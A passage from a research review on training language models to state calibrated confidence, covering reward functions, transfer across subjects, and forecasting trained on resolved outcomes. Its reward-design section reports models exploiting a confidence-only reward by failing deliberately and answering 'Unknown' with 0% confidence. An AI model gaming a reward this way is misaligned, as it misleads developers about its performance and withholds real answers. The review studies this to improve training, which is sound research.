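They conclude that calibration is a skill that a model can learn separately from factual knowledge. The rise in AUROC on factual questions, which the model had not practised on, supports this, since it shows that the model had become better at telling which facts it was likelier to know. But the model still didn't recognise that it knew almost none of them. It answered only 6% of the questions correctly, while its calibration error implies that it stated about 50% confidence on average. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the score of about 0.05 it would have received for always stating 6%.

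In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit a badly designed reward by training Qwen 2.5 3B with 13 different rewards. When the reward depended only on confidence, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions.

In theory, doubling the confidence penalty makes deliberate failure score higher than trying to answer correctly on any question that the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, the model trained this way answered 53% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest correctly, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence,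 which a developer who looked only at calibration might mistake for an improvement.

Rewards that can't be exploited in this way still have different effects in practice. They are all highest on average when the model states the true probability, but some punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Training never finds the exact optimum, and Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. An investor loses more by overestimating a model's chance of being right than by underestimating it, so a reward that punishes overconfidence more could suit financial predictions. But it might also make the model less accurate. The reward that most strongly favoured underconfidence lowered accuracy on the easiest problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

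### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

All these methods need answers that someone can grade, so they can help in a low-feedback domain only if the model's improved self-assessment transfers there from domains where feedback is plentiful.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested two kinds of transfer. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on examples that included a target confidence. To set the target, they had the model answer each question several times, measured how often its answers agreed, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the target for such an answer would be about 60%.

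The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The tests covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). Some versions of the models also learned to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the confidence that GPT-4.1 mini stated for single answers.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Trained on confidence | Trained on confidence and comparisons |
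|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved in all three new subjects, and accuracy hardly changed, so greater skill doesn't explain the improvement. Calibration improved in medicine and law but seemed to get worse on misconceptions. A model may give the same wrong answer every time to a question about a common misconception, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

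Transfer between tasks was much weaker. Training a model to state its confidence did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to choose did not improve the confidence it stated. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate skills instead of a general ability to judge their own uncertainty. Answering a user who asks "How good are you at predicting share prices?" takes another kind of judgement, which neither task trains.

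Results can also vary between models trained in the same way. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on HotpotQA with a version of the Brier score. Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia and from 0.38 to 0.20 on misconceptions, but barely changed on questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Qwen's ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.13.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

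These studies show that some of the benefit carries over to new subjects, but they don't show what the models learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined that question in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), using ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely it was to answer correctly.

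The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Each set had separate topics for training and testing, so a model might train on other medical specialties and then face questions about ophthalmology. For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency was how strongly the probabilities concentrated on any one option, right or wrong:

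consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The table shows three possible cases with four options.

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 1% | 0.88 |
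| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

A model that uses consistency to judge its accuracy will be equally confident in the first two cases, although it is almost certainly right in one and almost certainly wrong in the other.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test topics, and it improved for every model and every set of questions. The comparison exaggerates what training achieved, because Yax and colleagues measured confidence differently before and after. The models first stated a number, but after training the researchers read the prediction from a probe of the model's activity, which was trained along with the model. Probes often outperform stated confidence even without such training.

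After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the arithmetic test correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On the medical test, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many medical questions, the model reliably chose a wrong answer and its confidence was far too high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its accuracy was often close to zero.

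Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used sums that fell in difficulty between those the models had trained on, whereas the medical test covered new specialties. To check this explanation, they tested every model on every question set. When models had trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. When they had trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on every set. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence also moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

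A model could learn how accurate it is on a topic from its record there, just as an outside observer could. It can check how consistent its own answers are on any topic, even without a record. Consistency is therefore the more general form of self-knowledge, but it can't reveal a false belief that the model holds firmly. The researchers found that models learned to use consistency early in training and to follow accuracy only later.

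The study tested only small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Arithmetic also differs from medicine in ways other than its distance from the training questions. For example, a model's accuracy at arithmetic may depend in a simple way on how long the numbers are. But the comparison of individual questions suggests that distance matters too.

If the result holds for forecasts, a model's confidence in a field without outcomes would mostly follow the consistency of its answers. Such a field provides no training questions, so everything a user asks there is likely to be far from the training data. The confidence would be useful when the model's answers vary, as Gemini 3 Pro's often did on ultrasound cases, but not when the model keeps making the same mistake.

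### Evidence for broader transfer

Other studies of small models have had more encouraging results. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before working on a problem, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger model. The reward was +1 if the decision matched the model's record on that problem and −1 otherwise. They trained some models on mathematics and others on science, then tested them all on 722 programming problems.

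The test's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the problems a model can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1, and random decisions would score about 0.5 or a little less. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted every problem and scored 0.41. After training on science, it scored 0.63. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 after training on mathematics. Neither model's programming ability changed much.

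Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models had simply learned which problems are hard in general, using another model, OLMoE, to measure difficulty. After they accounted for OLMoE's success on each problem, the decisions still correlated with the trained model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. When they accounted for the trained model's success instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Moran and Whiting found in models without such training. But one other model is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect how hard the problems are for most models.

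In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made copies of a model, added a little random noise to each copy's parameters, scored the copies and moved the model towards the best ones. Each copy answered trivia questions and stated separately whether it knew the answers. It earned 2 points for a correct answer that it claimed to know, nothing for a wrong answer that it claimed to know, and 1 point if it said that it didn't know, whether or not its answer was correct. Claiming to know therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a deliberate mistake never raises the score.

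Park and colleagues used a version of *d*′ to measure how well the models' claims separated right answers from wrong ones. Five models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterward, close to GPT-5.2's 0.94. The researchers report that the improvement carried over to new sets of questions, other languages and invented facts that the model had just learned. The invented facts are useful evidence because the model can't have learned from older text which of them are well known.

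These results may not conflict with those of Yax and colleagues, because consistency also carries over to new subjects. On mathematics, Yang and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, almost the same as the 0.78 they got by having the model answer five times and checking whether the answers agreed. A model that had learned to estimate its own consistency would do well on programming problems if its attempts varied when it didn't know the solution. It would also be responding to something specific to itself, as Yang and colleagues found. But estimating consistency would not help it notice an error it makes every time.

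Both studies also used questions with known answers, and had models give a yes-or-no judgement instead of a probability. A model that correctly reports that it can solve a programming problem may still be unable to report accurately whether its share-price predictions are right 52% or 60% of the time.

### Training on forecasts after the outcome is known

Developers can avoid the problem of transfer by training a model directly on forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. Another model wrote the questions from news articles published between July 2024 and January 2025. Qwen was given only news from before each forecast, and all the events resolved after Qwen's knowledge cutoff. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability Qwen gave to the actual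 outcome.

The researchers then tested the model on two sets of questions from February 2025 onwards, one from the same automatic process and one written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Metaculus (293): Brier score | Metaculus: ECE | News questions (500): Brier score | News questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
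| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Before training, the model did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Afterwards, it clearly beat a model seven times its size. Its remaining calibration error on Metaculus is also smaller than it looks, because with so few questions even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of up to about 0.07 by chance.

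Much of the improvement probably came from making the probabilities less extreme. An average calibration gap of 0.218 adds at least its square, about 0.05, to the Brier score, and training lowered the score by 0.07. A simple correction such as Platt scaling, fitted to the same 5,120 outcomes, might therefore have achieved much of the gain. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their method with such a correction or report the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for producing this kind of training data.

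Later projects have extended the approach to models that search for their own information. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5 on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Training improved the model's calibration by 30 to 40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. Its error score of 0.254 was slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but on 265 questions that difference is too small to be good evidence of which model is better.

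### How delay and noise limit this training

The questions in these projects resolve soon after the forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, outcomes arrived within days to several weeks. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), from November, combined questions from betting sites with automatically written ones that resolved three to seven days after the forecast.

This limit is hard to avoid, because each outcome has to become known after the model's knowledge cutoff but before its training ends. If a model's knowledge ends in January and its training ends in September, its training forecasts can look at most eight months ahead. To train on five-year forecasts, a developer would have to use a model that knows nothing about the past five years, or wait five years and end up with an outdated model.

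*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions that are still open and rewards them once the outcomes are known. The models therefore can't remember or look up the answers, but the developer still has to wait for the outcomes.

Another way to get more from each outcome is to have a model forecast the same event repeatedly as news arrives. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on such sequences, whereas most earlier work used one forecast per event. This can teach the model to update its forecasts, but it doesn't produce more outcomes. If a model makes ten forecasts of an election, training scores all ten against the same result.

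Noise causes a different problem. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is ideal, yet training will penalise the model for it three times in ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based on a single outcome can lead a model to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened. Luck averages out over enough independent outcomes, but long-range questions rarely provide that many.

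Some training methods also turn noise into overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traced one such error to GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation so that every question has a similar influence on training. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model trained with a logarithmic reward tries forecasts of 70% and 90%.

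| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Difference in favour of 90% | Difference after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 80% | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.25 | +2 |
| It doesn't happen | 20% | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Average | | | | −0.02 | +1.2 |

Before the division, the two forecasts receive nearly the same reward on average, with 70% slightly ahead. A confident miss is rare but brings a large penalty. The division makes that miss count no more than an ordinary success, so training pushes the model strongly towards 90%. In the paper's experiments, GRPO produced highly overconfident models, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. Turtel and colleagues used a version of GRPO without the division.

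This error matters much less for mathematics problems, whose answers don't depend on chance. A method that works well on mathematics could therefore make a model's financial forecasts more overconfident.

Training on market prices could reduce both delay and noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, uses prices from betting sites in place of some outcomes. If an event has a true chance of 60% and the price is five points off, the price's squared error as an estimate of that chance is 0.0025. The outcome, coded 1 or 0, has an expected squared error of 0.24, almost a hundred times as much. The price is also available immediately. But a model trained on prices learns to reproduce the market's estimates, including its mistakes, and most medical and long-range questions have no market.

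Developers may therefore have to train models on short-range forecasts and then rely on those models for long-range ones. They could partly test now whether calibration carries over, by training a model on questions that resolve within a week and testing it on questions that take six months. Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons in training and reported only overall scores, so their results don't show whether calibration worsens as the outcome gets further away.
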